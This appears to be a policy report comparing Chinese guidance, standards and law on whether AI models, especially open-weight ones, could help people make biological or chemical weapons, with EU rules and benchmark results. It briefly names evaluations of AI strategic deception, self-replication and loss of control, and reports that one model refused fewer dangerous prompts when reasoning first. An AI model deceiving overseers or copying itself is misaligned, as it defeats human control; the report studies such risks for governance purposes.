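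There were signs of a change in 2026. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as far-reaching as barring public release. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), under which the rules for a model would depend on its risk. A September brief in AI Safety in China noted that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

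DeepSeek has gone further on its own account. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out its three levels:

- L1: the model's assessed risk is below that of the strongest open-weight model in a reference group, and DeepSeek may release the weights.
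- L2: the model reaches or exceeds that mark but stays below a reference group of frontier models, and DeepSeek must meet extra conditions before releasing the weights.
- L3: DeepSeek may release the weights only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model. An internal ethics committee of at least seven people, from management, safety, legal and other teams, oversees the policy. The policy is more definite about release than anything in Framework 1.0, but it is a company's promise about its own conduct. The first two levels also depend on what other developers have released. When another developer releases a more dangerous open model, the threshold for L1 may rise, and DeepSeek could then release a model that it would have held back a month earlier. This is partly reasonable, because a second dangerous model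 adds less risk than the first. But if several companies follow the same rule, each can use another's release to justify its own.

### The generative AI security standards

China's most detailed tests for chatbots are in a different set of documents. In February 2024 TC260 published TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document companies use to assess themselves when they register a public service with the authorities. It is formally guidance, but a company that ignored it would have trouble registering, so it has more practical force than the Framework.

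In the general provisions of TC260-003, TC260 tells service providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be careful with systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also asks them to focus on the risk that people could use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260-003 came out a little over six months before Framework 1.0. Its wording is better targeted than the Framework's because it leaves out nuclear weapons and missiles, for which materials and engineering are larger obstacles than knowledge.

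The warning has no test attached to it. An appendix lists 31 risks for companies to check in training data and in the model's output, in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
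- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable content, for services such as medical advice

Biological and chemical weapons are not on the list. A tester could include them under harm to national security or the catch-all entry for other content that the law prohibits, but nothing directs the tester to do so. "Promoting terrorism" refers to propaganda, and a model can give laboratory advice without promoting terrorism.

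TC260 set numerical thresholds for the 31 risks on its list. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs a separate bank of questions that the model should refuse, drawn from the first two groups of risks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A general reluctance to use numbers therefore does not explain the lack of a weapons threshold. These thresholds would also be too lenient for weapons. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but someone seeking help with a pathogen could ask twenty times in the hope of getting one answer.

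GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, made this material a recommended national standard. It kept the requirements on training data, model security and safeguards, along with the list of 31 risks. The required content tests therefore still do not cover weapons, so a company can pass without anyone asking its model about dangerous viruses.

The emergency-response guide's category of harmful content relies on the definitions in existing national AI standards. When TC260 leaves a danger out of the standard for testing chatbots, companies are less likely to look for it before launch or to recognise it as an incident afterwards.

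### A worked example

The table shows what the AI texts would require of a hypothetical Chinese laboratory, leaving aside biosecurity law, criminal law and export controls. The laboratory has no public chatbot and plans to publish the weights of a new model next month. Its own testers have found that novices using the model do much better on safe stand-in tasks for making a biological weapon than novices with only the internet.

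| Text | Before release | After release | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | Exclude weapons data; test the model, report the problems found and propose improvements | Service providers should monitor use and report incidents | No |
| Framework 3.0 | Take timely measures against risks to human survival | Users should respect the limits on downloading and using open models | No |
| 2023 interim measures | Nothing, since there is no public service | Nothing for the laboratory; companies that offer the model to the public in China must act on unlawful output | Yes, for public services |
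| TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | No required test for weapons | Companies that offer the model to the public test it for the 31 listed risks | Through registration, for public services |
| Emergency-response guide | Nothing specific to weapons | Companies running the model could treat weapons help as a content incident | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | No duty on the laboratory | No duty on the laboratory | Yes, but its tasks are for the state |

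A laboratory could cite the advice on data as a reason to delay the release while it tried to remove the dangerous knowledge from its training set. If it published the weights on schedule instead, it would not break any binding rule in the table. Nor would it have to tell the CAC what its testers had found, because the Framework's advice to report incidents is for service providers and is not compulsory.

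If the laboratory also ran a public chatbot on the same model, the interim measures would require it to block the chatbot's dangerous answers once it discovered them, correct the model and inform the authorities. These duties would cover only the chatbot, which the laboratory can already monitor, and not the downloadable version.

After release, other Chinese companies might build public services on the model. TC260-003 tells them to use only foundation models registered with the authorities, which gives regulators some influence over open models inside China. This system does not cover users abroad or those who run the model privately. The emergency-response guide recommends suspending the service or retraining the model, but neither step would change copies already downloaded. The testers' discovery is useful mainly before publication, when the laboratory has advice to follow but no binding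 duty.

### The same model under European law

The European Union's AI Act is a useful comparison because it is binding and covers open-weight models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its other duties but not from these. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

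The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one voluntary way to comply with binding duties. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, including CBRN weapons. Signatories define risk levels in advance, decide which are acceptable, and agree not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market.

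METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put the code into practice. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer. The framework defines tiers of dangerous capability and sets safeguards for each. In the worked example, the laboratory would place its finding in one of these tiers and check whether the safeguards were adequate. Account bans and output filters would offer very little protection for a model that people can download and alter, so the laboratory would probably have to remove the knowledge from the model or keep the weights private.

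For a model sold or released in Europe, the laboratory would have to assess the danger and act on the result, and could expect a regulator to check. The Chinese AI texts recommend some of this assessment and action, but make none of it compulsory for a laboratory that only publishes model weights.

The European rules also have gaps. The code lets developers set their own risk tiers, so European regulators have not set a numerical threshold for biological uplift either. A small biological design tool could fall well below the computing threshold even if its output were very dangerous. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw an open model, people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

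European law may already influence Chinese developers. The four risks in DeepSeek's policy match the four in the EU code almost exactly, apart from radiological and nuclear weapons, and the policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk". The Chinese standards would not have led DeepSeek to this set of four. A company that wants to sell in Europe has a practical reason to organise its safety work this way, though DeepSeek may just have thought it was a good list.

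### Is flexible guidance enough?

Supporters of the Chinese approach have a good argument that it can adapt faster than legislation. TC260 has published three editions of the Framework in three years, while the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. The third edition addressed AI agents soon after companies began to use them widely. A law that specified a biological test in 2024 might have relied on questions that every good model can now answer, and an outdated test can give false reassurance.

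Guidance can also influence companies without being law. Wen Yuheng argues in China Daily that the third edition can help companies win users' trust as well as give regulators a benchmark. In Wen's view, the right amount of safety depends on the risks that appear as a technology develops, so the balance between safety and innovation should not be fixed in advance. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described to CCTV a similar approach to testing, in which companies assess themselves, outside experts verify the results, regulators carry out spot checks, and the tests change as the technology does.

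The main criticism is that none of this guidance specifies when a developer should stop. A regulator can use the Framework to check whether a company monitors its service or has an emergency plan. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish is much harder, because Framework 1.0 sets no level of biological capability at which its advice changes. Two laboratories could get the same test result, make opposite decisions, and both say they had followed the guidance.

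Thresholds are hard to set well. CNAS warns that some judgments may be wrong if nobody can measure dangerous capabilities reliably, and that an open model that passes a badly set threshold spreads worldwide. These problems are a good reason to update tests often, but a poor reason to have no threshold, because each laboratory would then have to decide alone whether to publish.

The drafters have also done less well at revising the guidance on weapons than on AI as a whole. Flexible guidance is only useful if they revise it, and by 2025 they had not improved the advice on weapons data.

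China could close part of the gap and keep most of the flexibility. A binding rule could require developers to test whether advanced models would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and to report the results to a regulator before publishing the weights. TC260 could leave the tests and thresholds in guidance and revise them every year.

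## Thresholds and tests from state-backed laboratories

Chinese researchers have gone further than TC260 in defining when a model becomes too dangerous to release. The most developed attempt is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise. Version 1.0 appeared in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework is separate from TC260's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework. It is not legally binding, and neither organisation can inspect or fine companies.

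### Yellow and red lines

The Shanghai framework has two kinds of limit. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment based on version 1.0, describes what a developer should do in each of the three resulting zones:

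- Green: deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: strengthen the safeguards and control the deployment.
- Red: suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough.

The developer places a model in a zone by considering three factors, which the laboratory calls the deployment environment (where people will use the model), the threat source (who might cause harm with it) and the enabling capability (what it can do). The same model can therefore fall into different zones depending on how the developer releases it. For example, a chatbot that is good at fixing failed experiments is less dangerous if the developer knows who its users are and can close their accounts.

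The 2025 assessment has three biological scenarios, in which AI makes known agents easier to obtain, makes existing agents more harmful, or speeds up the creation of new ones. The possible attackers range from novices with basic equipment at home to groups with hundreds of researchers and good facilities, a much wider range than TC260's "non-experts" or its "extremists and terrorists". The laboratory divides an attack into six stages, from the first idea to release and amplification, and considers where a model would help. Advice on failed experiments matters most at the building stage, and the experts the laboratory cites expect it to help novices, lone specialists and smaller groups the most.

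In the chemical scenarios, which are shorter, AI might identify new toxic compounds, improve production routes or help people avoid detection. The laboratory gave biology priority because biological weapons are cheap for the damage they can do, easy to conceal and potentially very disruptive.

All this is more specific than TC260's weapons entries, mainly because it identifies abilities that an evaluator can test. The laboratory also proposed an early warning for cyberattack if a safety score falls below 0.6 on one hacking benchmark or 0.5 on another. It marked human experts' scores as the level of concern on its charts of biological skill.

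### Lower thresholds for open-weight models

The yellow zone is difficult to apply to open-weight models. In version 2.0, its safeguards include identity checks on users, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy it. These measures work only while the developer controls access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document that Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai published in November 2026, addresses this problem.

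The recommended options for a yellow-zone model are a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model online while the developer decides whether to release the weights. If a model crosses a red line before release, the recommendation is to suspend or postpone the release. If the danger becomes clear only after release, hosting sites and other companies have to respond as best they can.

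Tse and colleagues also argue that open-weight models need lower capability thresholds than closed ones. A company with a closed model can assess the system it runs, with its filters and monitoring. The developer of an open model should instead assess what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights after retraining them. Such a group could then republish the altered model for people with no technical skill. This reasoning seems right, and it addresses a weakness in China's official chatbot tests, which concern services offered to the public.

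The companion adds a fourth factor, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Checks on DNA orders, for example, make a society more resilient to biological misuse. Under this scheme, a release crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three factors exceeds this resilience. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another. This complicates open-weight releases, because the developer cannot choose which societies receive the weights.

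The authors want developers to weigh the four factors together in a "holistic judgment" instead of setting a test for each. This lets developers consider circumstances that a single score would miss, but two careful developers could disagree about the same model. The companion recommends the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below them. DeepSeek's release policy also depends on what others have released. Tse and colleagues acknowledge one problem with such comparisons, which is that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and they advise developers to review the trend periodically.

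The companion gives some support to TC260's advice to exclude weapons knowledge from training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Filtering doesn't solve the problem of retrieval, which TC260 raised in 2025, and researchers don't yet know exactly which training texts produce which abilities.

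Z.ai has a commercial interest in open release, which is a reason to read the companion with some care. The companion's example of good practice is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. This is at least evidence that a Chinese developer can delay releasing weights without being legally required to.

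### What the laboratory's tests found

For its July 2025 assessment, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models from seven developers. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Four of the biological tests give a good idea of the results:

- BioLP-Bench contains 800 cases in which someone has put errors into a laboratory protocol, and the model must find the one that would make the experiment fail.
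- ProtocolQA uses multiple-choice questions about fixing protocols.
- WMDP-Biology has 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.
- SOSBench-Biology has 600 prompts about biological hazards and measures how often the model refuses.

The table shows results for selected models, in per cent. A higher score means more ability on the first three tests and more refusals on the last.

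| Model | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | WMDP-Biology | SOSBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.4 | 48.1 | 84.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-3-32b (Alibaba) | 18.9 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b (Alibaba) | 8.9 | 19.4 | 73.5 | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 30.3 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 95.6 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 45.1 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 74.8 |

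Only two of the 18 models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, exceeded human experts at finding errors in protocols, although the laboratory announced that frontier models now did so. Neither is Chinese. The best Chinese model on this test, Alibaba's QwQ-32b, scored 21.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of all the models on ProtocolQA, but that test was multiple-choice.

The Chinese models compared worst on refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused about half of the SOSBench prompts, more than any other Chinese model but fewer than every closed American model. The open models from Meta and Mistral refused 18% to 74%, so low refusal rates were not unique to Chinese models.

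In a separate test of 297 openly dangerous questions, Qwen-3-32b refused 79% when it answered directly, but only 36% when it first reasoned step by step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, refused more of the SOSBench prompts with reasoning than without it. The laboratory was right to worry about the effect of reasoning on safety, but the effect depends on how a developer trains the model.

No model crossed a red line in any of the areas tested. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory was "unable to rule out" that most of the models were in the yellow zone. It would have needed detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to reach a firmer conclusion. A yellow rating calls for controlled deployment, but that conclusion would have come too late for the eight Chinese models, which were all already open to download.

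These scores are now out of date. Version 1.5 of the assessment, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), covers cyberattack, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biology or chemistry. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting in the laboratory, so the human baseline of 2025 would probably no longer help a developer much in deciding which models deserve extra caution.

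### Outside measurements in 2026

Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers for four risks: cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it was the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks, and its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

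The August announcement is alarming, but it covers frontier risks in general and does not measure how much easier it has become to make a biological weapon. Concordia AI is independent of most of the developers it tests, though it co-wrote the Shanghai framework and the companion with Z.ai.

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The grades cover each company's safety as a whole, so they are at best indirect evidence about biological or chemical risk. DeepSeek's grade also predates the release policy the company published in December.

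### Why benchmarks are weak evidence of uplift

None of the four benchmarks compares people with and without a model, as an uplift study would. A good score shows that the model can answer questions, but not whether a novice would ask the right questions, understand the answers and carry out the work.

Alibaba's small Qwen-2.5-7b scored 73.5% on hazardous knowledge, well above the human experts, but only 19.4% on ProtocolQA, where experts scored 79%. Anyone who relied on it in a laboratory would have received poor advice, despite its high knowledge score. The expert baseline for hazardous knowledge is unreliable because it comes from just two people. Every model in the study beat that baseline, so the comparison could not distinguish the most capable models from the least.

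The laboratory's "safety score" for protocol work has a different problem. It is the average of a model's error rates on the two protocol tests:

safety score = ½ × [(1 − BioLP-Bench accuracy) + (1 − ProtocolQA accuracy)]

By this formula, Qwen-2.5-7b scores about 0.86, DeepSeek-R1 about 0.51 and o4-mini about 0.45. Qwen, a small model, ranks as the safest because it is bad at biology, although it refused only 13% of the SOSBench prompts. The formula measures dangerous ability reasonably well, but calling the result "safety" is misleading because an improvement that helps an honest biologist lowers the score.

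The main limitation, which the laboratory acknowledged in its report, is that automated benchmarks are proxies. The laboratory said that studies with human participants would measure the risk most directly, but argued that benchmarks give developers a preliminary idea of the danger and show when a fuller evaluation is worthwhile. This is a good reason to use benchmarks as a yellow line, but it would not justify using them alone to clear a model for release, and the laboratory did not use them that way.

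The tests could also miss some dangers. The laboratory left out models that do biological research on their own and chatbots connected to biological design tools, because no standard benchmarks existed for them. It acknowledged that these systems could give attackers a different level of help.

Specialists disagree about which way the error is likely to go. SecureBio, which makes a test of virology knowledge, treats the link between benchmark results and real-world risk as an open question in its *2025 in Review*. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, worry that poor benchmarks create a false sense of security. They dispute the common view that hands-on skill, which people cannot easily learn from text, is a strong barrier to making biological weapons. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical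 syntheses to make an explosive. It shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult skills alone, but it is a single example and involves explosives rather than pathogens.

Western developers have not solved the measurement problem either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for lacking the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, but the current version no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had reached them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that companies differ in how they define thresholds and how often they test. The Shanghai framework is consistent with this practice and is fairly open about what its evidence can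 support.

### From the laboratory to official standards

Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs WG9, the working group that TC260 set up on 20 March 2026 to draft China's AI safety standards. Its vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and two other technical bodies close to the state, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou also co-wrote the laboratory's risk assessment with Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), which included work on red and yellow lines for biological and chemical risk.

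Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, had earlier explained TC260's 2025 Framework in a commentary on the CAC's website, China Daily reported. Wang described the Framework's core aim as keeping technology under human control.

There is little sign so far that the laboratory's thresholds have followed the same route. At WG9's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results. But the priorities TC260 published on 4 April were grading the security of AI applications, assessing companies' security capabilities, human-like AI services, agents, guardrails and data protection. Weapons are not on the list, though a standard on guardrails or grading could cover them. WG9 may also revise TC260's January 2025 plan for AI safety standards, which the committee had not updated after the second edition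 of its Framework.

Tests for weapons risks could also come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry whose staff include a vice-chair of WG9. In February 2026, CAICT added "misuse in dangerous domains" to its AI safety benchmark, along with deception and loss of control. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new risks, and its first published results were about AI agents on phones and other devices. CAICT normally publishes results without naming the models, so outsiders might learn that some Chinese models had failed a weapons test without learning which ones.

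*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), a project led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, proposes a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Two legal scholars at Tongji University think that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models or track their spread. They have suggested a permanent centre that would bring together industry, safety experts and regulators to assess these models. Its highest risk tier would cover very capable models that could pose serious threats if used maliciously.

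A weapons threshold would probably fit best in TC260's planned standard on grading. The drafters would have to decide whether a worrying test result should stop a release or only lead to more tests. Starting with more tests seems better, because for most of the models it examined, the laboratory could not tell from benchmarks alone whether they had crossed the yellow line.

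## The Biosecurity Law and rules for the life sciences

Producing a pathogen designed with AI takes DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and Chinese law controls much of this physical work far more strictly than it controls AI models. The main text is the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), which binds companies, institutes and individuals and carries penalties. Its weakest point is the step where a digital sequence becomes physical DNA, because China does not legally require the companies that make DNA to check their orders or their customers.

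### What the law covers

The Biosecurity Law covers much more than weapons. Article 2, as published in the Standing Committee's gazette, includes disease outbreaks, biotechnology research, pathogen laboratories, human genetic resources, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes, bioterrorism and biological weapons, and other related activities. The law's origins predate Covid-19, since biosecurity was already on the Standing Committee's agenda in October 2019, according to a list kept by NPC Observer, a website that follows Chinese legislation.

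The Standing Committee amended the Biosecurity Law on 26 April 2024, in a decision that also changed the laws on agricultural technology and the protection of minors, according to the amended text. That grouping suggests an administrative update more than a new policy on weapons. Because the laws now assign responsibility for human genetic resources differently, the National Health Commission issued revised rules on 11 November 2026 to replace those of the science ministry, Xinhua reported. The official English translation is of the 2020 version, so some of the ministries it names may be out of date.

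Article 10 of the Biosecurity Law puts the "central leading body for national security" in charge of biosecurity strategy, with a national mechanism to coordinate the ministries. The articles on research and laboratories give most of the work to the science, health and agriculture ministries, with a role for the police. They give no role to the internet regulator, whose standards committee writes the AI Safety Governance Framework. If an AI model helped someone design a virus, the case would therefore involve two groups of officials working under different rules.

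### Three tiers of research

Article 36 of the Biosecurity Law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk by the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. The ministries must publish the standards and lists for each tier. Under Article 37, researchers identify the tier of their own project and respond if the risk changes.

Only "legal persons lawfully established within the territory of China" may do high- or medium-risk research. A legal person is an organisation such as a company or university, so this excludes anyone working alone. The organisation must get official approval or put the project on record, and it must assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan.

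A project's tier depends on the harm it could cause, whatever tools it uses, so using AI does not in itself change the tier. But the tier could change partway through if an AI design tool proposed an alteration that would make an organism more dangerous. Article 37 would require the researchers to notice this and act.

Under Article 39, buyers of listed "important equipment and special biological factors" must register them and report to the government, and individuals may not buy or hold them. ("Biological factors" is the translators' term for organisms, toxins and other bioactive substances.) The article does not name any machine, though a DNA synthesiser would be an obvious candidate for the list. It is unclear whether the ministries have published full lists under Articles 36 and 39. Without them, a laboratory would struggle to know which projects need approval and which purchases it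 must register.

Synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, comes under these general rules. The Biosecurity Law's definition of biotechnology research includes "synthesizing" organisms. The science ministry had earlier tried to regulate the field with its 2017 measures on the safety of biotechnology research. In March 2019 it published a draft regulation to replace general advice with firmer rules. The draft covered any work done "to research, utilise or transform organisms", according to CMS's *China releases the draft Safety Management Regulations for Biotechnology Research and Development* (2019). It is not binding as a draft, and the tiers in the Biosecurity Law now matter more.

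The government is also funding research on the problem. *国家重点研发计划“生物安全关键技术研究”重点专项2025年度项目申报指南* (2025), a call for proposals under the national research programme, offers about 103 million yuan for biosecurity projects. One of its five themes is identifying and responding to dual-use biotechnology. This suggests that officials do not yet consider the problem of recognising dangerous research solved.

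### Pathogen laboratories

The rules for laboratories that handle pathogens are older and more detailed. Article 44 of the Biosecurity Law forbids individuals from setting up such a laboratory or experimenting on pathogens. Article 45 requires experiments to take place in a laboratory of the right safety level, and Article 46 requires approval from provincial or higher authorities for work on highly pathogenic microorganisms, including suspected ones. The institution's head and the laboratory's director are responsible for its biosecurity. The police supervise the security of high-level laboratories, and the director must approve everyone who enters.

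A catalogue from the National Health Commission (2023) gives each listed human pathogen a hazard class and sets the laboratory biosafety level required for different kinds of work with it. An inspector can therefore check whether a laboratory is suitable for the agent it handles. None of China's AI texts is as precise about weapons risks.

The rules are this precise only for agents that have a name. A newly designed organism would not be in the catalogue, although Article 46 would still apply if its makers suspected that it was highly pathogenic. They might have little reason to suspect this, particularly if a design tool had proposed a sequence unlike anything in nature.

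The State Council's regulation on pathogen laboratories also has a limited scope. The 2004 text defines an "experimental activity" as research, teaching, testing or diagnosis involving strains or samples of pathogens. Work done only on a computer, such as designing a virus in software, involves neither, so the regulation would not count it as an experimental activity.

Chinese specialists have found problems even in the physical controls. In *我国高等级病原微生物实验室管理政策制度现状与展望*, Zhao and Zhu (2023), of the China National Center for Biotechnology Development, reviewed the rules for high-level laboratories and identified weaknesses in the regulatory system, the classification of risks, technical standards, institutional responsibility, professional entry requirements and training. These cover most of what makes a laboratory rule work in practice, so the law's strict wording does not prove that it is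 strictly enforced.

### Bioterrorism and biological weapons

Chapter VII of the Biosecurity Law contains the clearest prohibition in any of the texts. Article 61 bans the development, manufacture, acquisition, storage, possession and use of biological weapons. It also makes it illegal to "instigate, finance, or assist others" to develop or obtain them. The article names no actor, so it covers terrorists, company employees and lone scientists. A person who knowingly used an AI model to help someone build a biological weapon would violate it, even though the article does not mention AI.

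Articles 62 and 63 require departments of the State Council to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism or weapons production. Together with the military, the departments must also monitor the trade, manufacture, transfer and release of such items. "Technology" is broad enough to include a biological design tool, but a tool would be covered only if the departments listed it. Most of the chapter's remaining articles concern rescue work after an attack and weapons left in China by past wars.

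Article 85 of the Biosecurity Law defines bioterrorism as using pathogens or toxins to endanger health and cause panic for a "certain political purpose". Releasing a toxin over a private grudge would not meet this definition. The article's definition of biological weapons does not require a political purpose. It closely follows the BWC and covers agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful purpose, whoever holds them. The ban in Article 61 therefore covers more than bioterrorism, the term used in the chapter's title.

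The articles on ordinary research specify actors more often. Article 38 names legal persons, Articles 39 and 44 name individuals, and Article 84 covers foreign organisations and individuals who bring dangerous biological agents into China. Under Article 87, the Central Military Commission makes separate rules for the armed forces, and these rules must follow the law's principles. The law therefore gives civilian ministries no direct authority over military biology.

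### Penalties

The table gives the main penalties in the Biosecurity Law for work that could contribute to a weapon.

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology work that the state prohibits (Article 74) | Fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these are at least 1 million; fines for the people responsible and bans from the field for ten years to life |
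| Failing to follow national safety norms for research (Article 75) | Warning and possible fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan; an order to stop if the violator refuses to correct the problem or causes serious harm |
| Running a pathogen laboratory as an individual, or buying listed items without registering them (Article 78) | Warning and possible fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan |
| Pathogen work in a laboratory of the wrong level, or without approval (Article 76) | Order to stop, surrender or destruction of the pathogens, and a warning; dismissal of those responsible if disease spreads or other serious harm follows |

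The fines do not always match the danger. Article 76 sets no fine for working on a dangerous pathogen in an unsuitable laboratory, but Article 77 sets a minimum fine of 200,000 yuan for selling used laboratory animals. One reason may be that the drafters copied an older rule, since Article 76 closely follows a penalty in the State Council's 2018 revision of its laboratory regulation.

The Biosecurity Law sets no specific fine for violating its ban on biological weapons. Under Article 82, any violation that amounts to a crime goes to the criminal courts, where a weapons case would belong. A negligent supplier is harder to prosecute, because a company that sold something dangerous without checking the buyer might not have known enough to be guilty of assisting a crime.

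### Ethics review

China's general measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require institutions that do sensitive research in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee. Outside experts must also review a short list of activities. The list includes using synthetic biology to create new species that could greatly affect human life, values or the environment, and some kinds of AI, such as highly autonomous decision systems for uses that pose safety or health risks.

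These measures are among the few Chinese rules that apply to both biology and AI, but the list treats the two separately. A biological design tool that only proposes sequences does not create a species and might not make automated decisions, so the list may not cover it. A committee could still examine the project under its general duty to consider risks. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures specifically on AI ethics, so the gap has received some official attention.

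Newer rules on medical research are stricter but less relevant to weapons. A State Council regulation that took effect on 1 May 2026 requires new biomedical technologies to pass scientific and ethical review before researchers try them on people. According to Xinhua, the health authorities can stop a study if they find a risk. The regulation protects patients, and someone making a weapon has no reason to run a clinical study. Ethics guidelines on human genetic data followed in May 2026 and mainly address privacy, security and discrimination, according to MLex's *China tightens oversight of human genetic data with new ethics guidelines* (2026).

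Ethics review also depends on honest applicants. Like the voluntary codes that Chinese scientists have helped to write, it can lead a well-meaning scientist to change a risky project, but someone with bad intentions would avoid the committee.

### Are Chinese companies required to screen DNA orders?

Many biologists order DNA online by sending a sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. It can then fill, delay or refuse the order.

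China has no mandatory national system for screening gene synthesis orders, according to a late-summer 2026 ChinaTalk article. Some of its largest companies screen voluntarily. In 2017, BGI Bio-Solutions joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders and customers. GenScript is also a member. The consortium relies on membership fees and voluntary cooperation, and it cannot inspect or punish companies that don't join.

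ChinaTalk suggests that parts of the Biosecurity Law could plausibly support a screening requirement, citing Article 63. That article directs the government to monitor how people obtain and transfer dangerous organisms, toxins and technologies, so it could be a legal basis for a future rule, but it currently imposes no duties on synthesis companies. Article 39 comes closer to a screening requirement, but its duty to register falls on the buyer and applies only to listed items.

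How much this matters depends on which companies are outside the voluntary system. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, by ChinaTalk's figures, and firms with roughly 80% of global capacity already screen. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Both findings can be true if the large companies screen and most small ones either do not or do not announce it. The count of companies is more worrying than the share of capacity, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

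Other governments have moved towards mandatory screening. On 5 November 2026 the United States issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) described the policy and its weaknesses in China Science Daily. The policy exempts privately funded researchers and machines already in use, and the agency in charge has no guaranteed budget for it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also worried that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers. A Chinese rule would face the same problems, although it could cover every customer from the start.

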